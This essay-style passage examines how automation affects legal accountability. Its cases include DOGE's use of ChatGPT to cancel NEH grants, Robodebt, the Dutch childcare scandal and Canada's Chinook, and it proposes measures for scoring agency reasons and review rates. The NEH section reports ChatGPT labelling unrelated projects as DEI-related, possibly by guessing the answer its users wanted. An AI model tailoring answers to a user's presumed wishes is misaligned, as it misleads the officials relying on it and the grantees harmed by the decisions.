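In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers, museums and other organisations. Several scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in unusual detail how officials chose which grants to cancel.

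The NEH normally decides on grants slowly. Outside experts review each application, staff make recommendations, a council that includes 26 private citizens gives advice, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of earlier cancellations, all involving grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated how closely each grant made under President Biden related to DEI and similar subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered a grant. They read the short project descriptions in a spreadsheet and never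 opened the applications.

Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT each description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

Asked whether projects related "at all" to diversity, ChatGPT answered yes for a plan to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, because it shared "valuable cultural heritage". It answered yes for a new edition of the laws of ancient Rome because it would add to understanding of Roman history. It also flagged a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated question what answer its users wanted. The ruling reports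 no test of this, and the wording of the question may explain much of the result, since almost anything about history or culture relates to diversity in some way.

Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, who didn't know ChatGPT had written any of it. On 1 April McDonald asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh turned him down. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the rationales, he agreed that they gave no reason to treat the grants as DEI.

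The grantees saw none of this. DOGE emailed them a form letter from an outside account, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. According to the letter, the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". Nobody had found that the individual recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

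DOGE thus produced two sets of reasons, a template for the public and a column of individual explanations for internal use. Neither seems to have had much effect on which grants were cancelled. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Yet it cancelled only 1,057 as DEI, so roughly 400 must have been listed for some other reason.

In court, the government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, Associated Press). It also argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the government. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could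 not point to a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale, so the record contained no overrides, in the previous section's terms.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The ruling on DOGE's authority also concerns Congress's control of spending, because Congress had entrusted the money to the NEH's chair.

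She did not decide whether the cancellations failed the *State Farm* test. That claim arose under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act, and two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether district courts can hear such claims about grants. The ruling makes the government answerable for classifications it obtains from a model, but leaves open whether a rationale written by a model can count as a reasoned explanation.

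The evidence about ChatGPT nearly stayed out of the case. The government first filed 27 documents as its complete record, none of which described how the grants were selected. In an *Order* on 22 December 2025, McMahon (2025) told the government to search the files of every agency involved and to produce Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson for depositions (questioning under oath). The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. It withheld another 96 as privileged until McMahon ordered it to hand them over, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

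Fox's use of ChatGPT made the process easier to reconstruct. The spreadsheet held each description next to ChatGPT's answer, so the judge could go through the rationales one by one. Fox would have left much less evidence if he had made the same judgements in his head.

But few cases receive this much attention. American courts rarely look beyond the agency's own record or let anyone question officials about their thinking. These plaintiffs had the backing of national associations and were challenging a conspicuous mass cancellation, and it still took them about nine months to get the documents. A claimant with one refused benefit and no lawyer has almost no chance of obtaining depositions. The case shows that a court can discover how an agency got its generated reasons, but we can't infer from it how many agencies have done something similar without being examined.

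The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August. By then the NEH had offered to reinstate the grants (Times Higher Education, *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle*, 2026). Because the government must obey the ruling during the appeal, the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, advised grantees to go ahead with their paperwork and gave them a deadline of 13 July (ACLS, 2026).

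### Scoring the reasons

Researchers can score an agency's reasons for its decisions if the agency gives them a random sample of decision letters and the file for each decision. Four indicators seem usable, though agencies can game all of them to some extent.

The simplest measure is the share of decisions that come with individual reasons. Two people independently cross out the standard text in each letter, along with names, dates and reference numbers, and check whether what is left gives a fact about the case and connects it to a rule. They should report decisions that involve discretion separately, since a single number may be a sufficient reason for the others. The NEH's form letter would score zero. An agency could easily raise its score by inserting a harmless detail from the file, such as the claimant's age, or by having a model write a paragraph for each person. If DOGE had pasted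 ChatGPT's answers into its letters, its score would have risen sharply even though its decisions would have been the same.

Text similarity shows how far an agency repeats itself across files. A common method breaks each letter into every sequence of, say, five consecutive words, and compares the two resulting sets, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The score is the number of sequences that appear in both letters, divided by the number that appear in either. If two letters have 200 sequences each and share 180, the score is 180 ÷ 220, or 0.82, which suggests a template. If a language model rewords one letter so that only 10 sequences still match, the score falls to 10 ÷ 390, or about 0.03, even though the reasoning hasn't changed.

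High similarity between letters isn't always bad, because similar cases deserve similar reasons, so it is more useful to compare letters about very different files. If a man with epilepsy and a woman with a damaged spine receive the same paragraph about their ability to work, the agency has probably not explained at least one of the decisions. To allow for rewording, researchers can compare the claims in each letter instead of the words. But a model can also vary the claims, so measuring similarity works well for detecting reused templates but poorly for detecting generated reasons.

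A more demanding indicator is whether changing the facts an agency cites would change its decision. Researchers take each fact in a letter, alter it in a copy of the file, and have the case decided again by someone who hasn't seen the original decision. For example, if the letter says the worker was refused partly because she walks her dog, they remove the dog walking from the file. If she is still refused, the dog walking probably wasn't a reason for the original decision.

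This produces two scores. The first is the share of the facts cited in the letter that mattered to the decision. If a letter cites four facts and only one of them would reverse the refusal if altered, the score is one in four. The second is the share of the facts that mattered which appear in the letter. If the researchers find three facts in the file that could each have reversed the outcome, and the letter mentions one of them, the score is one in three. The second score is important because an agency can hide its real reason behind true statements about something else.

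The test is easy to run on software but harder to run on people. Officials differ from one another, and the same official may decide differently on another day, so several officials would have to decide each version of a file. A genuine reason can also fail the test. If the worker has too few contributions and can also still do her old job, changing only one of those facts leaves the refusal in place, so researchers have to change both together.

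When a model writes the letters, the altered file has to go to whoever makes the decision, not only to the model, which will explain whatever outcome it is given. Researchers can check for this quickly by giving the model the same file with the opposite outcome and asking lawyers to compare the two letters without knowing which one the agency sent. If the lawyers find both equally convincing, the agency's letter is very weak evidence of why it made its decision.

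An agency could game the test by citing a fact that changes the outcome but isn't its real reason. For example, it might cite a missing form when it refuses people it considers undesirable, but let others send the form late. The people it refused would have been approved if they had included the form, so the letters would pass the test. Researchers would notice only if they also compared how the agency treats other people with the same missing form.

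The fourth indicator is whether an outsider can reproduce the outcome from the record. For a rule-based program, researchers run the stored version on the stored data and count how often the results match the original ones. For a decision by an official, an independent reviewer decides the case from the file as it stood on the day of the decision. Outcomes from language models are harder to reproduce because the same prompt can produce different answers and suppliers retire old versions. An agency that relies on one needs to keep the prompt, the version, the settings and the original output.

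A high match rate can be misleading when nearly all the outcomes are the same. On the figures in McMahon's ruling, someone who knew nothing about the humanities and simply cancelled every grant would have matched DOGE in about 97 per cent of cases (1,477 out of 1,517). Researchers should therefore measure how much the record improves on the crudest guess:

R = (m − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Here *m* is the reviewer's match rate and *b* is the match rate from always choosing the most common outcome. If an agency refuses 90 per cent of claims and the reviewer matches 95 per cent of its decisions, R is 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5. This means that a reviewer using the record makes half as many errors as someone who always guesses refusal.

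Agencies can game reproducibility by cleaning up the record after a decision. A judge could not tell from the 27 documents in the humanities case how DOGE had chosen the grants, but another agency could have filed a record that only seemed to explain its choices. Locking and time-stamping the file at the moment of decision would prevent this. Time stamps also show whether the reasons were recorded before or after the decision, but an official who makes up her mind, asks a model for arguments and only then enters her decision will still appear to have started with the reasons.

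Of the four measures, the test of altered facts comes closest to measuring what *Chenery* and *State Farm* are supposed to protect, because it examines the decision as well as the letter. The counts of individual reasons and similar text are easy enough to run on every letter an agency sends, and are best used to decide where to look more closely.

The humanities grants would be a good case to practice on because the spreadsheets with the staff's ratings and DOGE's own review are public (ACLS, *Federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*, 2026). Researchers could rerun the grant descriptions with a neutral question, or with a definition of DEI, and count how many answers change.

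### The letters that humans used to write

Defenders of automation can fairly point out that human officials also write boilerplate. An official with sixty files to get through will copy the paragraph that survived the last appeal. Officials also decide first and look for reasons afterwards, as the commerce secretary did with the census, without using a language model. Even in the humanities case, people wrote the form letter, and two people chose to read only one column of a spreadsheet. Much of the absurdity came from ChatGPT, but DOGE could have cancelled the grants without it.

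So these scores, like the share of decisions closed to challenge, need a baseline from before automation. If 28 per cent of an agency's letters now cite a fact that would have changed the outcome had it been different, and 30 per cent did when officials wrote them, the agency has a serious problem that automation didn't cause.

To compare the letters fairly, researchers would mix those from before and after the change, remove the dates and letterheads, and have the same people score them all. They would also need to compare similar cases. Agencies tend to automate simple decisions first, leaving officials with the difficult ones, which are harder to explain. Comparing this year's automated letters with this year's human letters could therefore make the software look better than it is. It would be better to compare, for example, refusals of back injury claims from 2019 with those from 2026.

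The NEH can't supply such a baseline, because it had cancelled so few grants before 2025. Its older award decisions still show why the comparison has to cover more than the final approval. Chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time, so by override rate alone they look similar to Fox with his spreadsheet. But experts had read the applications before the recommendations reached the chair.

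An agency has to collect its baseline before it switches systems. Old letters may survive in an archive, but the altered-facts test also needs officials who still decide cases the old way. Once they have retired or spent two years approving a model's drafts, it is too late to give them a changed file and find out how they would have decided it before the switch.

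## Whether people can still challenge decisions and courts can still correct them

A letter with genuine reasons doesn't help the disabled worker if she can't tell that the decision is wrong, or if her hearing comes three years later. Courts and tribunals control an agency only through the cases that reach them, and most decisions never reach them. One way to measure that control is to follow an agency's wrong decisions and see how many are noticed, challenged and corrected.

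### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

To get a wrong decision corrected, the person affected has to notice that something may be wrong and challenge the decision. A tribunal or court then has to hear the challenge and reverse the decision, and the agency has to comply. If the same fault harmed other people, the agency also has to correct their cases.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions in a year. Of the people affected, 40 per cent notice, and half of those bring a challenge. The tribunal hears three quarters of the challenges and reverses 80 per cent of the decisions it hears. The agency complies with 95 per cent of the rulings. The number of corrected decisions is

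10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 1,140

None of these rates looks alarming on its own, but together they leave almost nine in ten wrong decisions standing. Because the rates multiply, halving any one of them halves the share of wrong decisions that are corrected. If the agency's letters become so vague that only 20 per cent of people notice an error, review weakens as much as it would if the legislature closed half the hearing rooms, even though the legislature has not voted on the change.

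An agency can make up for all these losses by correcting similar cases. If the 10,000 errors come from one faulty line of code, and the agency reopens every affected case after losing once, one determined claimant can get them all corrected. If the agency pays only the people who win, the other 8,860 decisions stay wrong. Automation makes such shared faults more common, but it also makes the victims easier to find, because the agency can search its records for everyone the faulty line affected.

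Tribunals usually count challenges, hearings and reversals, but hardly anyone counts the people who never noticed an error, so researchers would have to survey claimants or audit the letters that notify people of decisions. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that in June 2026 two of the society's committees asked that notices of automated decisions clearly tell people whether they can seek review, by when, and what to do next. A researcher could check a sample of letters for all three items in an afternoon.

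The effective review rate summarises the middle of the sequence. It is the share of all decisions that an independent body examines. Reconsideration by another official at the agency doesn't count, because that official isn't independent. A case that a tribunal dismisses for a missed deadline doesn't count either, because the tribunal never examined the decision.

### When decisions outgrow hearings

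Suppose an agency makes one million decisions a year, people challenge 2 per cent of them, and the tribunal can hold 25,000 hearings a year. The tribunal receives 20,000 challenges and hears them all, so the effective review rate is 2 per cent. The agency then automates and makes five million decisions a year. If people still challenge 2 per cent of them, the tribunal receives 100,000 challenges but can hear only a quarter, and the effective review rate falls to 0.5 per cent.

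With D for the number of decisions, c for the share that people challenge and K for the tribunal's capacity, the rate is

E = min(c × D, K) ÷ D

In this example, the tribunal keeps up until the agency reaches 1.25 million decisions (25,000 ÷ 0.02). Up to that point, automation doesn't change the effective review rate. Beyond it, the tribunal can't review any more cases, so the rate falls as the agency makes more decisions, even though no official has done anything to avoid the tribunal.

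The other 75,000 challenges join a queue, which after one year would take three years to hear. Some claimants will then give up or settle for less than they are owed, and others won't file a challenge at all. The share of decisions that people challenge may therefore fall, which would make the tribunal seem to be coping.

A fall in the share of decisions that get a hearing matters less if the cases are alike, because one hearing may test the coded rule applied to everyone. The legislature can also fund more hearings. A falling share therefore indicates a loss of control only if hearing capacity stays fixed, the cases differ, or the agency applies each ruling only to the person who brought the case.

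### What success rates can hide

Governments often cite the share of challenges that succeed as a sign of how well an agency decides. In the August 2026 speech *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, Wallace (2026), an Australian opposition MP, said the federal tribunal overturns the agency in around 80 per cent of disability insurance cases, and told the government to take a hard look at itself. The government probably should, but the figure doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the agency's decisions are wrong, because people choose which decisions to contest.

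Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. People challenge 20 per cent of the wrong decisions and 1 per cent of the right ones, and the tribunal always reaches the correct answer. The tribunal receives 2,000 justified challenges and 900 unjustified ones, so 69 per cent succeed. The agency then switches to letters that explain less, and people challenge only 5 per cent of the wrong decisions. The tribunal now receives 500 justified challenges and the same 900 unjustified ones, so 36 per cent succeed.

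The agency has made the same number of mistakes as before, and the number of wrong decisions that nobody challenges has risen from 8,000 to 9,500. Even so, it could announce that the tribunal now overturns its decisions about half as often.

A real improvement could produce the same figure. If people still challenged 20 per cent of wrong decisions, a success rate of 36 per cent would mean that the agency's error rate had dropped from 10 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. The number of challenges would be similar under both explanations, about 1,500 in one case and 1,400 in the other. To tell them apart, someone has to check decisions that nobody challenged. If tribunal members examined a random sample of 1,000 decisions and found 100 errors, they could estimate the agency's true error rate at roughly 8 to 12 per cent.

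George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) is the classic account of which lawsuits reach trial. In their model, both sides estimate who would win and settle when the answer is clear to both, so the cases that reach trial are the close ones. If the two sides have equal amounts at stake, the plaintiffs' success rate at trial moves towards 50 per cent as the estimates become more accurate, whatever the law is and however badly defendants generally behave.

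The 50 per cent figure is a poor benchmark for government decisions because benefits agencies don't usually bargain over each refusal, and claimants often have little idea of their chances. Priest and Klein's point about unequal stakes is more useful. A claimant has one debt or one pension at risk, while the agency may have to change thousands of decisions if it loses. The agency therefore has a reason to concede the cases it would lose and fight the ones it would win. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an extreme example of this.

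### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A computer compared the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that people had declared when they claimed benefits. If the figures didn't match, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't respond or couldn't explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the reported period of employment, according to the official inquiry's description, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The system then raised a debt wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid.

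Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in a six-month job and claimed benefits only in the other six months, when she earned nothing. If her employer's report gave the whole year as her period of employment, the system treated her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It would then calculate that the department had overpaid her while she was out of work, even though she had declared everything correctly. The law based her benefit on what she earned in each fortnight, so her average over the year did not prove that she had been overpaid.

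Robodebt calculated debts by averaging income, which took simple division and no AI. The department had used averaging before, but rarely, and often with the person's agreement. Compliance officers had looked at the file and used their legal powers to get records from employers. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatches for each year of income. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three years of data, roughly fourteen times as many a year.

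The department had good reason to know that the method didn't work. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the inquiry's findings, describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. In the same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might be inconsistent with the legislation.

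People challenged their debts, and some won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He told the department to recalculate the claimant's debt from fortnightly pay records. A department lawyer reviewed the ruling, found no error of law, and concluded that there were no grounds for an appeal.

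The department kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at this first level, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second level would have made the cases public. The Department of Social Services did begin an appeal against a ruling of 4 May 2018, but dropped it. According to an earlier internal memo, the appeal would bring the question of legality into the open and undermine the "whole approach". The Department of Human Services also failed to tell tribunal members about the earlier rulings, so the next claimant had to win the argument from the beginning.

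The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017. According to the inquiry, the two departments set out to deceive the Ombudsman's office, partly by withholding the 2014 legal advice.

The department tried to avoid the Federal Court, but found this harder. After Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and on 27 November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, two years and eight months after Carney's ruling.

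The government then corrected the debts quickly and on a large scale. In 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion, and settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.772 billion, but saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million.

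The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) presented the inquiry's findings and 57 recommendations. The commission called the scheme neither fair nor legal and found that the availability of individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. The tribunal heard cases and reversed some decisions on the correct ground, but the department at most complied for the people who won and did not correct anyone else's case. A study of the tribunal's success rates would not have shown this.

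In Australia, automation increased the volume of debts and removed the compliance officers who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. People were responsible for the dishonesty, and agencies have ignored inconvenient rulings without automation. In the early 1980s, for example, the US Social Security Administration obeyed appeal courts in the cases of disability claimants who won, but refused to apply the courts' reasoning to other claimants in the same region, a practice lawyers call nonacquiescence. An agency that ignores a ruling does far more harm when a computer processes several hundred thousand files than when staff review 20,000 a year.

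### What Australia has changed since

The commission recommended that the departments track important tribunal rulings and alert senior officials to them, and that the tribunal publish first-level social security rulings on significant legal points. It also recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts all the recommendations at least in principle.

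In 2026 the government introduced an Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill. Critics and supporters describe it as dealing with the procedures of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024, and of the courts that hear migration cases, so it doesn't seem to cover decisions made by computers.

The bill still affects automated decisions indirectly, because it changes how many challenges get a proper hearing. Wallace reported that the tribunal had a backlog of more than 131,000 cases at the end of May 2026, about twice the figure five years earlier, and that it finishes only 43 per cent of cases within a year. In explaining the backlog, Wallace discusses tribunal reform and migration but doesn't mention automation.

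Under the bill, registrars, who are tribunal staff rather than members, could dismiss a case that has no reasonable prospect of success. *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill* (Taylor, 2026) reports the Law Council's objection that registrars don't go through the same merit-based appointment process as members. These dismissals would also make the effective review rate harder to calculate, because a registrar who reads the file and finds the claim hopeless has examined the decision in some sense, but not in the way a hearing would. The tribunal should publish the number of these dismissals separately, and the opposition has asked for annual reporting on how registrars use their powers.

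Tribunal members could also give their reasons orally in migration cases and write them down only on request. The Asylum Seeker Resource Centre's *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), a submission to the Senate, points out that the 35-day limit for applying to a court would run from the oral decision. An applicant would ordinarily have 14 days to ask for written reasons, and the tribunal would have another 14 to supply them. If both took the full time, the applicant would have a week left to read the reasons, find a lawyer and identify a legal error. Social security cases would keep written reasons, so someone challenging a debt from a future scheme like Robodebt would be better placed than an asylum seeker.

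An earlier law lets the tribunal decide more cases on paper. Parliament passed it on 5 February 2026, according to Hall & Wilcox's *No hearing?* (2026). This is a reasonable way to raise capacity and will keep up the number of decisions reviewed, but a claimant who says the computer has the wrong facts may lose her best chance to explain the error. Australia's workplace tribunal faces similar pressure. In *Reforms to bolster the Fair Work Commission*, the employment minister, Rishworth (2026), partly blames AI for the growing number of applications there.

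The member of parliament Chaney (2026) introduced a different bill that does address computer-made decisions, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate, let humans override high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review. It is a private member's bill, and such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

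### When courts hear the cases and still fail

In Robodebt, the tribunal interpreted the law correctly, but the department ignored its rulings. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the courts heard the parents' cases but sided with the tax authority for years.

The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year of childcare benefit because of small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the fees. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to select some applications for checks, and nationality was among the factors. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes or jobs. Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required full repayment and left no room to consider whether the demand was proportionate. The court reversed that position in October 2019. The government resigned over the affair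 in January 2021, and later that year the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict reading for too long.

All those appeals would count towards the effective review rate, so it needs to be paired with a measure of how closely reviewers examine each case. The Dutch case also complicates the claim that algorithms escape judicial review. The algorithm affected who came under suspicion, but the ruinous repayment demands rested on a reading of the statute that officials and judges shared. The judges could have rejected that reading without understanding the algorithm.

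### Canadian visa refusals

Court challenges to Canadian immigration decisions rose steeply after the immigration department began using Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, in 2018. Chinook shows the details of many applications as rows in a spreadsheet, so an officer doesn't have to open each file, and it supplies standard wording for refusal notes. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. Separately, the department uses data analysis to sort some visa applications and to approve the simplest at one stage, but officers make the refusals.

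Applicants have argued that the tool leads officers to skim files and give boilerplate reasons for refusals. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man argued that software had made the department's decision to refuse him a work permit. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, using information assembled by software. The judge added that a court has to ask if the decision was reasonable, whether or not AI played a part.

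That approach helps applicants, who can win by showing that the reasons don't fit the file, without proving anything about the software. But it doesn't examine how the officer reached the decision. If a spreadsheet column cuts off the sentence that explains where a student's tuition money comes from, the officer may never see it. The judge will see only a note about insufficient funds and a file that contains the full sentence, and may conclude that the officer read the sentence and wasn't convinced.

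The Federal Court received more than 24,000 immigration cases in 2024, about four times its yearly average in the five years before the pandemic. In May 2025 it gave applicants 75 days instead of 30 to complete their paperwork because it could not keep up. Most applicants need the court's permission to get a hearing, so hearings may not have risen as much as cases. A judge usually decides whether to give permission from written documents alone, without giving reasons.

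Causes other than Chinook could explain most of the increase. The department received far more applications after the pandemic and worked through a large backlog, so it would have refused more people even at the old refusal rate. In January 2024 the government capped study permits, and it tightened other rules at about the same time. More people claimed asylum. Lawyers and consultants learned to produce standard court applications cheaply, and some applicants now draft their own with AI. Government lawyers also make suing more attractive when they settle weak cases by offering a fresh decision.

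A better measure would be the number of court cases per thousand refusals, separated by type of visa. If refusals quadrupled along with the caseload, refused applicants are no more likely to sue than before. If this rate rose mainly in the visa offices that adopted Chinook first, and soon after they did, there would be much more reason to suspect that the tool contributed. The total caseload supports only the conclusion that the court's capacity has become a limit, as in the example of the agency with five million decisions.

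### How closely judges look

In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) considers whether judicial review suits automated decisions. English judges normally review one decision at a time. They rarely hear witnesses or order an agency to hand over documents, and rely instead on its duty to explain all the relevant facts to the court, known as the duty of candour. Claimants generally have three months to start a case.

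All of this creates problems when software makes the decision. A claimant may need the code or the design documents, an expert to interpret them, and the results of many other cases before she can show that anything is wrong. Sales suggests that the duty of candour should apply before a claimant sues, that courts should extend the deadline more readily, and that they should sometimes hear experts under cross-examination. Documents and sworn questioning were also needed in the humanities grants case to reveal how the agency had decided. In an earlier lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Sales also says that officials themselves may be unable to explain a system's output, and so unable to tell the court what it needs to know.

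Judges would learn more by reviewing the whole system, but English law limits this. In *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a test that would have let judges strike down a policy because it carried an unacceptable risk of unfairness. Judges may ask whether a policy directs officials to act unlawfully. The court thought judges were poorly equipped to assess statistically how often a policy goes wrong in practice, and it considered running administrative systems to be the executive's job.

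That is a serious argument about the separation of powers. Reducing errors usually costs money, so a judge who decides how many errors are too many comes close to setting the agency's budget. But the rule suits a written policy better than a program. A program may wrongly refuse 4 per cent of claims without containing any explicit instruction to do so, and the fault then shows up only in the statistics that judges are reluctant to consider.

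Sales proposes that courts get round this problem by gathering cases about the same system and hearing a few of them as pilots. Once there are signs of a systemic fault, courts could require the agency to explain how the system works and what results it produces, because the agency has that information and the claimant doesn't. This would reverse the burden that Robodebt put on benefit claimants. It wouldn't fully settle how many errors are too many, but an agency that couldn't explain its own error rate would probably lose.

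Existing law gives judges some power to check officials who approve whatever a computer suggests. When a statute gives an official discretion, she has to use it, and English courts can set aside a decision in which she simply followed someone else's view. Sales would ask whether the official had the authority and competence to change the result, and whether she considered all the relevant data.

Such an official may sincerely believe that she used her own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, those students noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. The size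 of the effect may differ for trained officials and judges, but the result is still a reason to be wary of an internal review in which the second official sees the same risk score as the first.

Researchers can test whether reviewers defer to the computer's recommendation by hiding it in half the files. If reviewers reverse 20 per cent of decisions when they can't see the recommendation and 8 per cent when they can, the review is less independent than it seems.

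How closely a court reviews a decision also depends on deference, the weight the court gives to an agency's own view of the facts, the policy or the law. From 1984, American judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a rule called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright*.

The change could matter a good deal to agencies. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, 2017) examined appeal court rulings from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 77 per cent of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and 39 per cent when judges gave the agency's reading no deference. The gap probably overstates the rule's effect, because judges may have been more willing to apply *Chevron* when they already thought the agency was right, and the parties chose their cases with the rule in mind.

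*Loper Bright* gives judges more control over some parts of an automated system than others. If a designer codes "income" to include a student loan, a judge can now decide, without deferring to the agency, whether the statute allows it. But the ruling did not change the standards for reviewing factual findings and policy choices. A court must still accept an agency's finding about a disabled worker's spine if substantial evidence supports it. If the statute lets the agency decide whom to investigate, setting the risk threshold at 60 or 70 looks like a policy choice.

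Courts may defer most to agencies' predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". An agency could describe a machine-learning model in those terms. Its case would be weaker if it had bought the model from a supplier and nobody on its staff understood it, since the expertise would not be its own. As agencies replace written rules with predictions, disputes may therefore move from legal questions, on which American judges have just gained power, to technical ones, on which they still defer to agencies. To test this, researchers could sort rulings on automated systems by whether they were decided on law, fact or policy, and compare how often the agency won in each group.

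### Who benefits when a claimant wins

Suppose a judge finds that a system has been applying the wrong rule for six years, and the claimant gets her money. What should happen to the 200,000 other people whose claims the same system processed?

Sales finds it hard to identify a case in which an English court granted a remedy while expecting chaos to follow, although English judges often insist that the law must prevail even then. In several cases, courts cited harm to the public as an additional reason for refusing a remedy. Automation could make this reluctance more important, because the more people a faulty system has harmed, the more disruptive it is to put things right. Sales suggests orders that do justice to the claimant but let the agency keep a generally effective system and take time to repair the fault.

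In the United States, *Trump v. CASA* (2025) narrowed the remedies federal courts can grant. Several district judges had barred the government from enforcing President Trump's birthright citizenship order anywhere in the country. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress has given the federal courts. An injunction may go only as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

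There are good arguments for that limit. Without it, a single judge could stop an elected government's policy everywhere, and opponents could choose a court where they expected to find a sympathetic judge. They needed to win only one case to block the policy, even if the government won all the others. But when a fault in a computer program harms many people, the limit makes those who haven't sued less likely to benefit from someone else's victory.

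She may still benefit from a class action, which the ruling left available. The Supreme Court had already accepted class actions for social security claims in *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979). But they take lawyers and money, and they may leave out people who never took their claims through the agency's own appeals. The newer ruling also left open whether judges can set aside an unlawful agency rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. That could be the most natural remedy for bad code, but only if a software setting counts as a rule, which is unsettled.

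For each ruling against an automated system, researchers could record how many people the same fault affected, how many of them had their decisions corrected, and how long the corrections took. For Robodebt, the number of other people whose decisions were corrected because of Carney's ruling would have been zero for more than two and a half years. The department had used computers to find hundreds of thousands of supposed debtors, and once it had conceded in court, it was able to find and repay some 381,000 people. This suggests that an agency may be able to work out who was affected even if it objects that it can't.

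## What the legislature loses when agencies automate

A judge who strikes down an unlawful debt enforces the benefit rules that the legislature wrote. The legislature also controls an agency directly, by deciding what it may do, asking how its work is going, setting penalties and approving its funding. Automation can weaken each of these controls without breaking a law, and often without anyone intending it.

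### Permission to automate

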